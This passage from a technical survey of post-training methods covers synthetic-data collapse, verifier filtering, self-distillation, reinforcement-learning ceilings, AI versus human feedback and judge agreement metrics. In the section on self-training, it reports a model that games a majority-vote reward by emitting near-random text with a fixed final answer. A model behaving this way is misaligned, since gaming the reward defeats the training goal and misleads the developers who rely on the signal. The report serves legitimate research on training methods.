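A model may stop improving even if its error stays bounded. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a mathematical result, known as strong model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt progress. This is compatible with the findings on accumulation, because Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether error keeps growing from round to round, whereas strong collapse concerns whether a larger dataset keeps reducing it. Both lines of work mostly assume that each model trains on everything the previous one generated, good or bad, which is rarely the case in post-training.

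### The generation-verification gap

A model often produces good answers that it cannot identify as good. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a small model to compute the eigenvalues of 5-by-5 matrices. They counted an answer as correct if it was within 1% of the true values. The model's ordinary output was correct 20.2% of the time. When the model kept 50 candidate answers, at least one was correct 60.4% of the time, but the candidate it rated most probable was correct only 19.2% of the time.

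Feng and colleagues then trained new models on the first model's answers. A model trained on ten million unfiltered answers, 50 times the size of the original training set, did worse than the model that had written them. When the researchers kept only answers within the 1% margin, accuracy nearly doubled.

A hypothetical example shows how a filter can help a model improve without a stronger teacher. Suppose that 30% of a model's answers are correct, and that a filter keeps 90% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it would keep 27 correct and 14 wrong ones, so about 66% of the remaining answers would be correct. A model that learned to reproduce this filtered set would improve from 30% to about 66%. If the filter instead kept half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, 15 correct and 35 wrong answers would remain. The share of correct answers would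 still be 30%, so the developer would have discarded half of the data without any benefit.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the improvement from filtering the generation-verification gap. For a generator $f$ and a verifier $g$,

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f)$$

where $J$ is average accuracy and $f_g$ is the generator's output after $g$ has filtered it. The gap in the invented case is 36 points. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the room available for it, here 36 out of 70 points, or 51%. In self-improvement, the same model serves as $f$ and $g$.

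A mediocre filter can be enough in principle. Feng and colleagues prove this for questions with two possible answers and unlimited data. If the filter keeps a share $\phi$ of correct labels and $\psi$ of wrong ones, a model trained on the filtered data becomes perfectly accurate whenever the generator's error rate is below

$$p_\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

With the rates above, $p_\star$ is 82%, so a generator that is wrong 70% of the time is good enough. At this threshold, half of the surviving labels are wrong, and above it the model learns the opposite of the truth. In language tasks, the generator can't be wrong as often, because the surviving mistakes often share a pattern that a model can learn.

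Song and colleagues measured the gap by having pretrained models write 128 answers to each question in two mathematics benchmarks and then grade them. The smallest models, including Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, had no positive gap under nearly all grading methods, although they solved some of the problems. Larger models that wrote out their reasoning before giving a grade always had a positive gap, and the relative gap grew with the computation used in pretraining. Most models could not improve themselves on factual recall, which makes sense because checking a fact from memory takes much the same knowledge as stating it.

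Repeating the process soon stops helping. The gap fell to about zero within a few rounds for both large and small models, and the answers became less varied. The invented case suggests one reason. If the filter always accepts the same kind of wrong answer, nearly all the wrong answers left after the first round are of that kind, so a second pass removes almost none of them and accuracy stays near 66%.

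Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove a similar result for linear regression. Retraining on filtered output improves the model at first, then moves it toward the verifier's estimate. A slightly inaccurate verifier can therefore help a poor model but hold back a good one. The amount of data also matters. In *Spend Wisely* (2025), models trained on reward-filtered output improved and then declined when every round used the same amount of data. Increasing the amount each round usually kept them improving, although some still declined after very long training.

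A model can sometimes filter its own training data better than a stronger model can. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on an eighth of a collection of news articles with professional summaries, then had it summarize every article. Llama-3 wrote better summaries by the study's measure, but it chose training examples no better than random selection. Llama-2's own selection worked better and produced a model that outperformed the original. Llama-2 tended to favor examples that were easy to learn, and it could draw on articles that had not been in its first training set, so the improvement did not come from its judgment alone.

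These results depend on a rough measure, since the researchers scored summaries by how many words they shared with the professional ones. A model trained on only the top-scoring eighth of the synthetic summaries beat one trained on the full set of professional summaries. But a developer without professional summaries couldn't select synthetic ones this way.

### When a model writes its own practice questions

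An average score can hide damage to particular skills. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on accumulated synthetic mathematics problems. They estimated its skills with a method from educational testing that infers what a student has mastered from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The model improved at skills where it was already strong, such as money and finance, but got worse at weak ones, such as algebra and scheduling. They attribute this to the model's tendency to write more of the kinds of questions it already handles well.

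The proposed remedy, KITE, prompts the model for questions about its weak skills and makes less likely wordings more common. It then samples several answers to each question and keeps the questions whose plausible answers differ in meaning. If all the answers agree, either the question is too easy or the model is confidently wrong. If they disagree too much, the question is probably too hard for the model.

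KITE raised the average score of Qwen-3-4B-Instruct on four benchmarks from 71.1% to 72.9%, compared with 71.9% for training on human data. For Qwen-3-1.7B, the score rose from 59.5% to 61.5%, compared with 60.7% with human data. These gains are modest. The model being trained supplied the questions, but KITE and every competing method still relied on a stronger model to check and label the answers.

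*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) also removed the outside grader. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 32 solutions to each problem. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common answer and 0 otherwise, and reinforcement learning made the rewarded solutions more likely. This works when, say, 40% of solutions are correct and the rest scatter across many wrong answers. If 30% are correct and 45% share the same wrong answer, training makes that wrong answer more likely.

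On two of three training sets, the model improved about as much as it did when trained with known answers, roughly doubling its accuracy on separate competition problems. On the third, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while training with known answers kept improving it. The reward rose sharply as accuracy fell, because the model had started to write near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which guarantees perfect agreement among its answers.

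A longer run on one of the two successful sets also collapsed. The researchers could avoid the collapse by stopping early, but they needed a small set of problems with known answers to determine when to stop. This is an unusually clear case of over-optimization, because agreement stopped being good evidence of correctness once it became the training goal.

### On-policy distillation and self-distillation

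A developer can also create teachers that are each stronger in one field but not overall, as in multi-teacher distillation. According to Interconnects, this method spread in 2026 because training mathematics, coding and tool use in a single run eventually makes one skill worse as another improves, and because separate specialists let teams work in parallel.

Nvidia used more than ten teachers to train Nemotron 3 Ultra and ran the process twice, updating the teachers for the second round. For MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft instead trained three specialists, fine-tuned a model on their written solutions, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

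In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores each token of a reply that the student wrote, and the score is positive where the teacher's probability is higher than the student's. After each update, the student writes new replies. Averaged over the student's possible choices at one position, the score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_S}\left[\log \pi_T(a) - \log \pi_S(a)\right] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_T)$$

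where $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise, so the lesson ends once the student matches the teacher.

The student writes the reply because, in use, it will have to continue from its own mistakes. If it trains only on the teacher's replies, its training includes no sentences that have already gone wrong. In a 1,000-token reply with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each token, the expected number of bad tokens is about 48 if the student never recovers from a mistake, and 0.1 if it recovers at the next token. Lambert gives the general form of this argument, in which the expected loss can grow with the square of the reply's length in ordinary imitation, but only in proportion to length when the teacher corrects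 the student's own attempts. He cautions that the proof comes from a simpler setting and is only an analogy for language models.

Self-distillation needs no separate teacher. The same model plays both parts, and the teacher's copy also sees a hint $h$, such as a correct solution or a note about a bug. For a token $a_t$ in a reply to prompt $s$, the score becomes

$$\log \pi(a_t \mid s, h, a_{<t}) - \log \pi(a_t \mid s, a_{<t})$$

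where $a_{<t}$ is the reply so far. Suppose the model is about to call a function that does not exist. It gives the faulty name a 50% probability without the hint and 5% with it, so the score is −2.30. A valid name that goes from 10% to 70% would score +1.95. After training, the model should avoid the mistake without needing the hint.

Cursor, a company that makes coding software, used this method for Composer 2.5, a coding model built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In Lambert's simplified account, the model first works through a coding task. A judge model then checks the work against a list of common bugs and inserts a hint where it finds a bug. The model recalculates its token probabilities with the hint in place, and training moves its probabilities without the hint toward the recalculated ones. Cursor combined this with other training signals, such as whether the code was correct.

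The hint supplies information the model couldn't find unaided, and the method works only if the model can use the hint. A wrong hint would teach the model errors just as efficiently. When the hint is one of the model's own correct solutions, the method also can't use prompts for which every attempt failed. Lambert's textbook includes a small program that trains a model to reverse strings of letters this way, and it has to skip those prompts.

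### Does reinforcement learning have its own ceiling?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards faces the same limit on hard problems. The algorithm that Shafayat and colleagues used compares each solution's reward with the average for that problem. If all 32 attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has about a 3% chance of solving it at least once in 32.

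In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues examined whether such training adds abilities or mainly makes existing ones more reliable. They compared models before and after training using pass@$k$, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both were given many.

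For example, suppose a model solves problem A 40% of the time and problem B 2% of the time before training, and training raises A to 95% but lowers B to zero. The model's average success rate on a single attempt rises from 21% to 47.5%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training methods of the time mostly made models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach, but found that distillation from a stronger teacher could add new ones.

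One objection is that the original models may catch up through lucky guesses. Answers on the American AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one about 63% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, and reports that trained models keep an advantage on this measure. Yue and colleagues also saw the original models catch up on code, where guessing is a less convincing explanation because a program has to pass tests.

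*ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, challenges the conclusion more directly. After much longer training on a wider range of tasks, its model solved some problems that the original model had failed to solve in a large number of attempts. Both findings can be right if short training mainly sharpens existing skills and long training on varied problems builds new ones from them. Even so, the original model may have been able to solve those problems, but so rarely that no solution appeared in the attempts it made.

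*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gives the idea of a ceiling a mathematical form. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues fitted the results of training runs to an S-shaped curve,

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $R(C)$ is the pass rate on held-out problems after an amount of computation $C$, $R_0$ is the starting rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed to get halfway there, and $B$ sets the steepness. With invented values of $R_0 = 30\%$, $A = 60\%$, $B = 1$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 10{,}000$ processor-hours, the pass rate is 45% after 10,000 hours, 54% after 40,000 and 58% after 160,000. The last 120,000 hours add about four points.

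Curves fitted early in a run predicted its later progress well, up to 100,000 processor-hours in the largest test. Some changes to the training method only made the model approach its ceiling faster, but others, such as changing the numerical precision of the network's final layer, moved the ceiling. A plateau under one method can therefore result from an engineering choice rather than a shortage of useful data.

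In the Interconnects conversation, Lambert similarly judges from experience that recipes centered on reinforcement learning, like the one for DeepSeek's R1, seem to have a much higher ceiling than older recipes with reasoning added. He is less sure that they benefit models of about 7 to 30 billion parameters.

Capability indices that combine results from many benchmarks continued to rise through 2026. This is evidence against a general halt in progress, but it doesn't isolate the effect of post-training data, because new models usually differ from old ones in pretraining too. Between the first and third versions of Llama, for example, Meta increased the pretraining data from 1.4 trillion to 15 trillion tokens and the number of processors from about 2,000 to 16,000, according to Schaeffer and colleagues. Reinforcement learning methods, tools and the computation spent on each answer have also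 changed. To measure the data's contribution, a developer would have to train several copies of the same pretrained model with the same method and amount of computation, changing only the post-training data.

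## How much human feedback is still needed?

Most requests to an assistant, such as for a summary or advice, have no answer key, so a person or a model has to judge the replies. On ordinary tasks of this kind, models trained on AI judgments have done about as well as models trained on human ones. Human judgments seem to add most where the AI judge is wrong, which can be a small share of cases.

### Replacing human labels with AI ones

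Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and AI feedback directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They used pairs of responses that people had already judged, covering summaries of Reddit posts, helpful conversation and harmless conversation. PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, then judged the same kinds of pairs. For summaries and helpful conversation, the model wrote out its reasons before choosing. The researchers showed it each pair in both orders and averaged the two results.

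For each task, the researchers trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels. They used each reward model to train a copy of the smallest PaLM 2 model with reinforcement learning. New human raters then judged responses from both trained models and from the starting model, which had only had supervised fine-tuning.

| Human raters' verdict | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
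|---|---|---|
| Summary better than the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful reply better than the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Reply harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

When raters compared the AI-trained and human-trained models directly, they chose the AI-trained model's summaries 50% of the time and its helpful replies 52%. Both models wrote longer summaries than the starting model, which may have impressed the raters. Adjusting for length lowered their win rates against the starting model to 61% and 59%, but left them just as close to each other. The raters judged about 2,000 sets of responses across all the tasks, so a difference of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

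Reward models trained on human labels, however, predicted people's choices better than those trained on AI labels. Their accuracy was 79.3% versus 74.2% for summaries and 76.0% versus 67.8% for helpful conversation. Lee and colleagues point out that the human-trained models' training and test judgments came from the same pool. Some of their advantage may have come from learning the habits of those particular annotators, which would not make new raters judge a response to be better.

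A second experiment gives another reason not to rely on reward-model accuracy. The researchers produced two sets of AI labels for summaries, one with a short instruction and one with detailed criteria and written reasoning. The labels from the short instruction produced a more accurate reward model (77.9% against 74.2%). But 59% of the time, raters preferred summaries from the model trained using the detailed instruction.

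Combining human and AI labels brought no benefit in this study. A model trained on both beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a model trained on human labels alone, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### Feedback or imitation?

Learning from a stronger model's preferences can be an indirect way of copying that model. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, tested this with ShareGPT, a public collection of prompts with answers from GPT-3.5. They fine-tuned models on the answers to 10% of the prompts, then trained them on GPT-4's preferences between answers to the other 90%. The second step often raised win rates by more than ten points.

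The researchers then skipped the preferences and fine-tuned the same models on answers that GPT-4 had written. For every model they tried, this worked at least as well as training on AI feedback. Much of the gain that developers had credited to AI feedback could therefore have come from the judge, GPT-4, being a stronger model than GPT-3.5, which wrote the example answers.

This experiment included no human labels, and Sharma and colleagues warn against applying the result to human feedback. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one, while a language model can write an answer as easily as it can compare two. The same AI model supplied the training preferences and judged the results, so the scores measure how well the models satisfied that judge.

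Lee and colleagues' results show that imitating a stronger model does not fully explain the improvement. When the smallest PaLM 2 judged the summaries, the trained model still beat its starting point 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the largest judged them. For helpful conversation, the researchers had the starting model itself rate each reply from 1 to 10 during training, and raters preferred the trained version to the original 66% of the time. A model can evidently use its own judgment to improve its writing a little, much as it can filter its own solutions to mathematics problems.

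### Sending the hard cases to people

If an AI judge is right about most pairs, a developer can save money by having people label only the pairs it gets wrong. Those pairs are hard to find without already knowing the right labels. To find them, *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) looks for labels that do not fit the pattern of the rest.

GPT-4o first labels every pair in the dataset, and a reward model learns from those labels. The researchers then use the reward model to check the labels it learned from. For each pair, they calculate

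$$\Delta = r(\text{response GPT-4o chose}) - r(\text{response GPT-4o rejected})$$

If the reward model gives the chosen response 3.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the gap is +2.5 and the label is probably correct. If the gap is −2.5, GPT-4o's label departs from the pattern in its other labels, so it is probably a mistake.

The method keeps the labels with the largest positive gaps and reverses those with the most negative ones. People then label pairs, starting at the edge of the reversed group, where the reward model's scores are less reliable. The next reward model trains on the trusted AI labels and the human ones, and each human label counts four times so that the far more numerous AI labels don't outweigh it. Many uncertain pairs in the middle stay out of the training set at first. The process then repeats, and people label about 1% of the full dataset in each round.

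After six or seven rounds, the final reward model relabels the whole dataset, and another model trains on the result. The table shows how often the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred this model's responses to those of a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

| Labels used for training | Helpful and harmless conversation | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
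| GPT-4o, plus 6–7% human labels chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus 6–7% human labels chosen by the method | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human, as originally recorded | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| All human, after corrections | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Targeted labels outperformed the same number of random ones by 5.6 points for conversation and 2.5 for summaries. The reward model also needed human labels to improve in a test that used the weaker GPT-4o mini as the first judge. Its accuracy on conversations was still about 75% after five rounds without them, but reached 87.7% with them.

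The claim that 6% of the human labels can outperform all of them needs more caution. When the method called for a human judgment, Xu and colleagues looked up the label stored in the dataset instead of hiring someone to label the pair. They had already trained a reward model on the original human labels and reversed every label it disagreed with, which was 25% of them for conversation and 20% for summaries. They then treated the resulting labels as correct. Some of the "human" labels therefore came from a reward model, which would make them easier for another reward model to predict.

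The original human labels beat GPT-4o's by only 1.8 points for conversation and 0.2 for summaries. Lee and colleagues likewise found human and AI labels about equally useful in bulk. Correcting the human labels raised the results by another 4.7 and 0.8 points. The labels' consistency may therefore have mattered more than whether they came from humans, although the experiment cannot fully separate the two.

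The method can also miss consistent biases in the AI judge, because it finds only labels that are inconsistent with the judge's other labels. This matters especially for style. If GPT-4o always preferred longer replies and people did not, the reward model would learn that preference too, and the affected pairs would look easy. Xu and colleagues guard against this by asking people about a sample of the trusted pairs, fewer than 0.1% of the dataset.

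Having people label a larger random sample of pairs would be a better safeguard against bias, which, unlike noise, does not average out over many labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) studies datasets with a few human labels and many AI ones. It defines bias as any difference between the probability that a person would prefer a given response and the probability that the AI judge would. Suppose an AI judge chooses the longer reply in 70% of pairs, and people do so in 55%. If people labeled 1,000 random pairs, the developer could usually estimate this 15-point difference to within about three points. If people labeled only the pairs that look hard, the developer could miss the difference entirely.

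### Does more human preference data help?

A developer can expand human feedback by collecting more comparisons to train the reward model, or by using more prompts when training the assistant against that reward model. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) found a clear benefit from more comparisons but little from more prompts.

Researchers studied a reward model's data using 11,000 mathematics questions. In one set of tests they varied the number of solutions per question from 5 to 40, and in another they kept 40 solutions per question and varied the number of questions. At a given dataset size, more questions helped more than extra solutions, and accuracy rose almost linearly as they added questions. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when students learned from a teacher's answers. But each solution in the reward model experiment was either right or wrong, so the result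 may not apply to preferences about tone.

The assistant itself soon gained little from more training. Hou and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on more than 200,000 prompts. Its scores on mathematics and coding tests rose quickly at first and then hardly at all, even though the reward model kept scoring its answers higher.

Using a larger reward model improved the assistant more than increasing the number of attempts per prompt. With a 9-billion-parameter reward model, the assistant's average score on five benchmarks rose from 50.7% before training to 52.3% with four attempts per prompt and 53.0% with sixteen. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average reached 53.5% with four attempts and 53.6% with sixteen.

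This advantage did not extend to general conversation. On the conversational parts of AlignBench, a Chinese test of how well assistants meet users' wishes, the smaller reward model produced the better assistant. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one may have memorized noise in the human preferences. Stronger assistants also gained less from the same reward model. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, a 9-billion-parameter assistant improved by an average of 4.4 points on reasoning tests, while a 200-billion-parameter assistant improved by 1.9. This would be expected if the larger assistant were becoming too capable for the reward model to judge well.

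Reinforcement learning with answer keys has since kept improving models over much longer training runs, so the early plateau probably came from the learned reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. If so, training hit a ceiling because the judge could no longer distinguish better responses from worse ones.

Adding prompts can even make a model worse. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), overall performance fell noticeably when the share of newly collected prompts rose from 10% to 20% or 50%. The paper's explanation is that good training prompts are scarce, so a larger collection contains more poor ones.

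Developers can also get more from a limited amount of human time. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, in *Balancing the Budget*, found that with fewer than 1,000 annotated examples, supervised fine-tuning alone gave the best results. The first few hundred hours of a small project are therefore better spent writing example answers than ranking them. For ranking, *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) reports significant gains from using people's earlier rankings to choose the next pair of answers, rather than choosing pairs at random.

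### What a ranking leaves out

A ranking records which response is better but not by how much. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) argue that this omission can prevent a model from learning the best behavior, even with unlimited, error-free rankings.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Three people ask an assistant for a weekend itinerary in almost the same words. The assistant can't tell what each of them wants, so it has to give all three the same kind of plan. It can offer a packed schedule, a relaxed one, or a flexible one with optional activities. The table shows how much each person would value each plan, out of ten.

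| | Packed | Flexible | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First traveler | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Second traveler | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Third traveler | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 20 | 27 | 10 |

The flexible plan is the best choice overall, but nobody ranks it first. Earlier research showed that standard preference training is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. With three options, each voter gives two points to their favorite and one to their second choice. The packed schedule wins with four points, while the flexible plan gets three and the relaxed one gets two.

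A different voting rule would not solve the problem. If all three travelers valued the flexible plan at 1 instead of 9, its total would be 3 and it would be the worst choice, but every traveler would still rank the three plans in the same order as before. A method that uses only rankings cannot distinguish the two cases, so whichever plan it picks will be a poor choice in at least one of them.

Zhao and colleagues extend this to language models by treating the possible requests as voters and the model's ways of answering as candidates. They assume that post-training mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. They also assume that there are far more possible requests than the model can tell apart. For any pretrained model and any method of learning from rankings alone, they prove that some goal exists for which

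$$\frac{\text{value of the best model that post-training could produce}}{\text{value of the model trained on rankings}} \ge \Omega\left(\sqrt{|S|}\right)$$

where $|S|$ is the number of ways the model can answer. The symbol $\Omega$ means "at least a constant times", so going from 4 ways of answering to 100 raises this minimum shortfall fivefold. More capable models thus have more to lose. The theorem concerns the worst case, though, and does not say how often real goals resemble it.

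One objection is that people's inconsistency reveals the size of a difference. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people choose the better response more consistently as the gap widens, so a developer with enough repeated choices could infer its size. This works only if the developer knows how inconsistency depends on the size of the gap. If people instead chose each response in proportion to its value, they would choose a response worth 10 over one worth 9 about 53% of the time, and a response worth 1 over one worth 0.9 just as often. The developer could then infer the ratio of the two values but not the difference between them. Zhao and colleagues prove that the shortfall can be even larger in this case.

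Real choices may not follow any such formula. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* points out that comparisons may not even be consistent with each response having a hidden quality score.

Zhao and colleagues believe that rankings have held back the training of reasoning. Reasoning models often backtrack, meaning they stop and reconsider a step. The researchers found that most of the backtracking in the DeepSeek R1 solutions they examined was unnecessary. Backtracking is still useful because the model can't predict when it will be needed. Like the flexible plan, it can be the best policy overall even if it loses most individual comparisons.

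To test this, they took 50 reasoning questions and found two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. This is suggestive, but the judge was a model, and the test left out problems where a direct answer goes wrong and backtracking would have corrected it. Telling annotators to reward backtracking would also help, but developers can write such instructions only for habits they already know are valuable.

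A few numerical scores can supply much of the information that rankings omit. In the travel example, asking one person to rate the flexible plan out of ten would show whether it was worth 9 or 1. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that keeps the shortfall below a fixed limit, however many ways of answering there are, and needs a number of scores proportional only to $\log^2 |S|$.

Annotators sometimes already supply part of this information, but developers discard it. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, annotators for some of Anthropic's early models rated how strongly they preferred a response on an eight-point scale, but the reward model was trained only on which response they preferred.

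*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) contains a similar theorem and reports a sign of the problem in practice. It tracked 100 examples outside the training set while a model trained on preference pairs with DPO, and the model got steadily worse on some of them. Training was trading off performance on some prompts against others, with no information about which mattered more.

These limits apply equally to human and AI rankings. An AI judge can score every response at almost no extra cost, but the scores are useful only if they reflect what people would value.

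### What human judgments cost

In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that a human preference label for a Reddit summary cost $0.67, about 11 times as much as an AI label at $0.06. They assumed that a human read 304 words at about $0.11 per 50 words and that GPT-4 judged each pair twice. For 2026, Lambert estimated $1 to more than $10 for a human label and less than $0.01 for an AI label, a ratio of at least 100. The two sets of estimates cover different kinds of work, so they are only a rough guide to the trend.

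At those prices, human labels for all 161,000 conversations in Xu and colleagues' dataset would cost between $161,000 and $1.6 million. Human labels for 6% of them would cost roughly $10,000 to $97,000, and AI labels for the whole set would add less than $1,610.

The price of a label is only part of the expense. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. At one to ten dollars per label, that would buy between 50,000 and 500,000 labels. Such a contract typically runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and the developer often has to throw out much of the early data because it is poor. Lambert thinks developers probably waste millions of dollars on data that never contributes to a finished model.

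Human labels also go out of date. A reward model learns best from responses like the ones it will score, so developers need new comparisons as their language model changes. Llama 2's developers collected preference data in 14 stages. An AI judge can label a new model's responses immediately, while Lambert says developers have to book human annotators for mathematics or coding weeks ahead. Vendors also tend to favor large or famous customers.

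For these reasons, many new teams skip human preferences and use AI labels or a ready-made reward model. Companies with popular products can also collect preferences by showing users two replies and recording which one they choose. These judgments cost little, but they can be noisy. Lambert gives an example from ChatGPT in which he had to choose between two almost identical replies.

### What people are paid to do now

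According to Lambert, apart from collecting preferences, developers now pay people mainly to write prompts and work on tasks at the limit of what models can do, rather than to write example answers. This work requires more expertise. Almost anyone can say which of two summaries of a Reddit post is clearer, but writing a hard chemistry problem takes a chemist, and noticing that an artifact in a museum exhibit never existed takes a curator.

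Experts' time also goes further when they write a task and its grading criteria than when they compare responses. A comparison covers only two responses, while an AI judge can apply written criteria to every response a model produces. Suppose a curator charges $100 to write the museum prompt and a rubric that includes the rule "every artifact must be real and documented". If the model makes 1,000 attempts during training, that work costs 10 cents per attempt. The rubric makes it easier for the AI judge to decide what matters, but the judge still has the difficult task of checking whether each artifact is real.

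Continued spending on human data could mean that AI feedback has failed to replace people. The experiments partly support this reading, since targeted human labels improved the results in Xu and colleagues' study and repeated training without them did not. Developers would also have little reason to accept long contracts, delays and wasted data if an AI judge costing less than a cent could do the same job.

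But the spending could instead mean that developers need people only for what models can't yet do. Lee and colleagues' results support this reading for everyday work, because an AI judge from 2023 could already replace human labels for summaries and ordinary conversation. The shift toward difficult tasks and expert authors also supports it.

The second reading seems closer to the truth, as long as the limits of a model's ability include matters of taste as well as technical difficulty. The pairs that benefited from human labels in Xu and colleagues' experiment were everyday conversations and Reddit posts, not advanced chemistry. An AI judge can be good at chemistry and still misjudge which apology sounds sincere. An expert's rubric would not necessarily correct that, because the person receiving the apology is the relevant authority on whether it sounds sincere.

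Spending is weak evidence either way. Lambert says that the balance between human and AI preference data used to train the latest models is unknown outside the companies that train them. Spending can also rise because experts charge more per hour, even as people make fewer of the judgments.

Paying for human labels also does not guarantee that people made them. An annotator who earns several dollars for a comparison could ask a chatbot to make it for less than a cent. The labels would then agree suspiciously well with those of an AI judge. A developer who took that agreement as proof that the AI judge could replace people would be mistaken, because it would only show that one model agrees with another.

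## How closely do AI judges agree with people?

When the grading criteria are clear, strong AI judges agree with people about as often as people agree with one another. On more subjective questions, their agreement with people ranges from human level to far below it. Even a judge that agrees with individual people more often than they agree with each other may be less reliable than a small panel of them.

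### How to measure agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict. Some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa removes it:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. If two judges agree on 80% of comparisons and chance alone would give 50%, kappa is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

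The correction matters most when one label is very common. Suppose a person marks 90% of replies as harmless. An AI judge that marks every reply as harmless agrees with that person 90% of the time, but its kappa is 0. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction and can handle more than two raters and missing labels.

For numerical scores, researchers often report correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ignores consistent harshness or leniency. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge that scores 0.3 points lower than people do. Its correlation with their scores could be 0.95 while its kappa is only 0.45. Such a judge could rank responses well but would fail too many of them against a fixed pass mark.

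AI judges are usually compared with how well people agree with each other on the same items, since there is little reason to expect a judge to reach a kappa of 0.9 where people reach 0.5. But a judge can have a similar kappa and still make different mistakes from people. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B labeled models' replies to users who disagreed with them, using four labels for what happened to the disputed claim. The judge's kappa with a person was 0.52, close to the 0.54 between two people. Yet on the items where both people chose the same label, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. When the researchers merged the four labels into two, for keeping or dropping the claim, this rose to 85.2%. The judge could usually tell whether a model had dropped its claim, but it often disagreed with people on the finer distinctions.

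### From 80% agreement to a replacement test

The claim that AI judges agree with people more than 80% of the time comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six models to the 80 two-part questions in MT-Bench. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its choice changed. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of comparisons of first-part answers, and people agreed with each other on 81%.

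Leaving out ties removed about a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people, probably including many of the hardest. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, while random choice would give 33%. Agreement also depended on which models were compared, because the six models differed greatly in quality. Without ties, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time on the most evenly matched models and nearly 100% on the least evenly matched. The 70% figure is more relevant to a developer choosing between two similar versions of an assistant.

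None of these percentages settles whether a model can take a person's place. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that gives a yes-or-no answer. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 examples. The researcher sets aside one person and checks, example by example, whether that person or the model is closer to the remaining people. Let $\rho^h$ be the share of examples on which the person does at least as well as the model, and $\rho^f$ the share on which the model does at least as well as the person. Ties count toward both. The model beats this person if the data show, with statistical confidence, that

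$$\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$$

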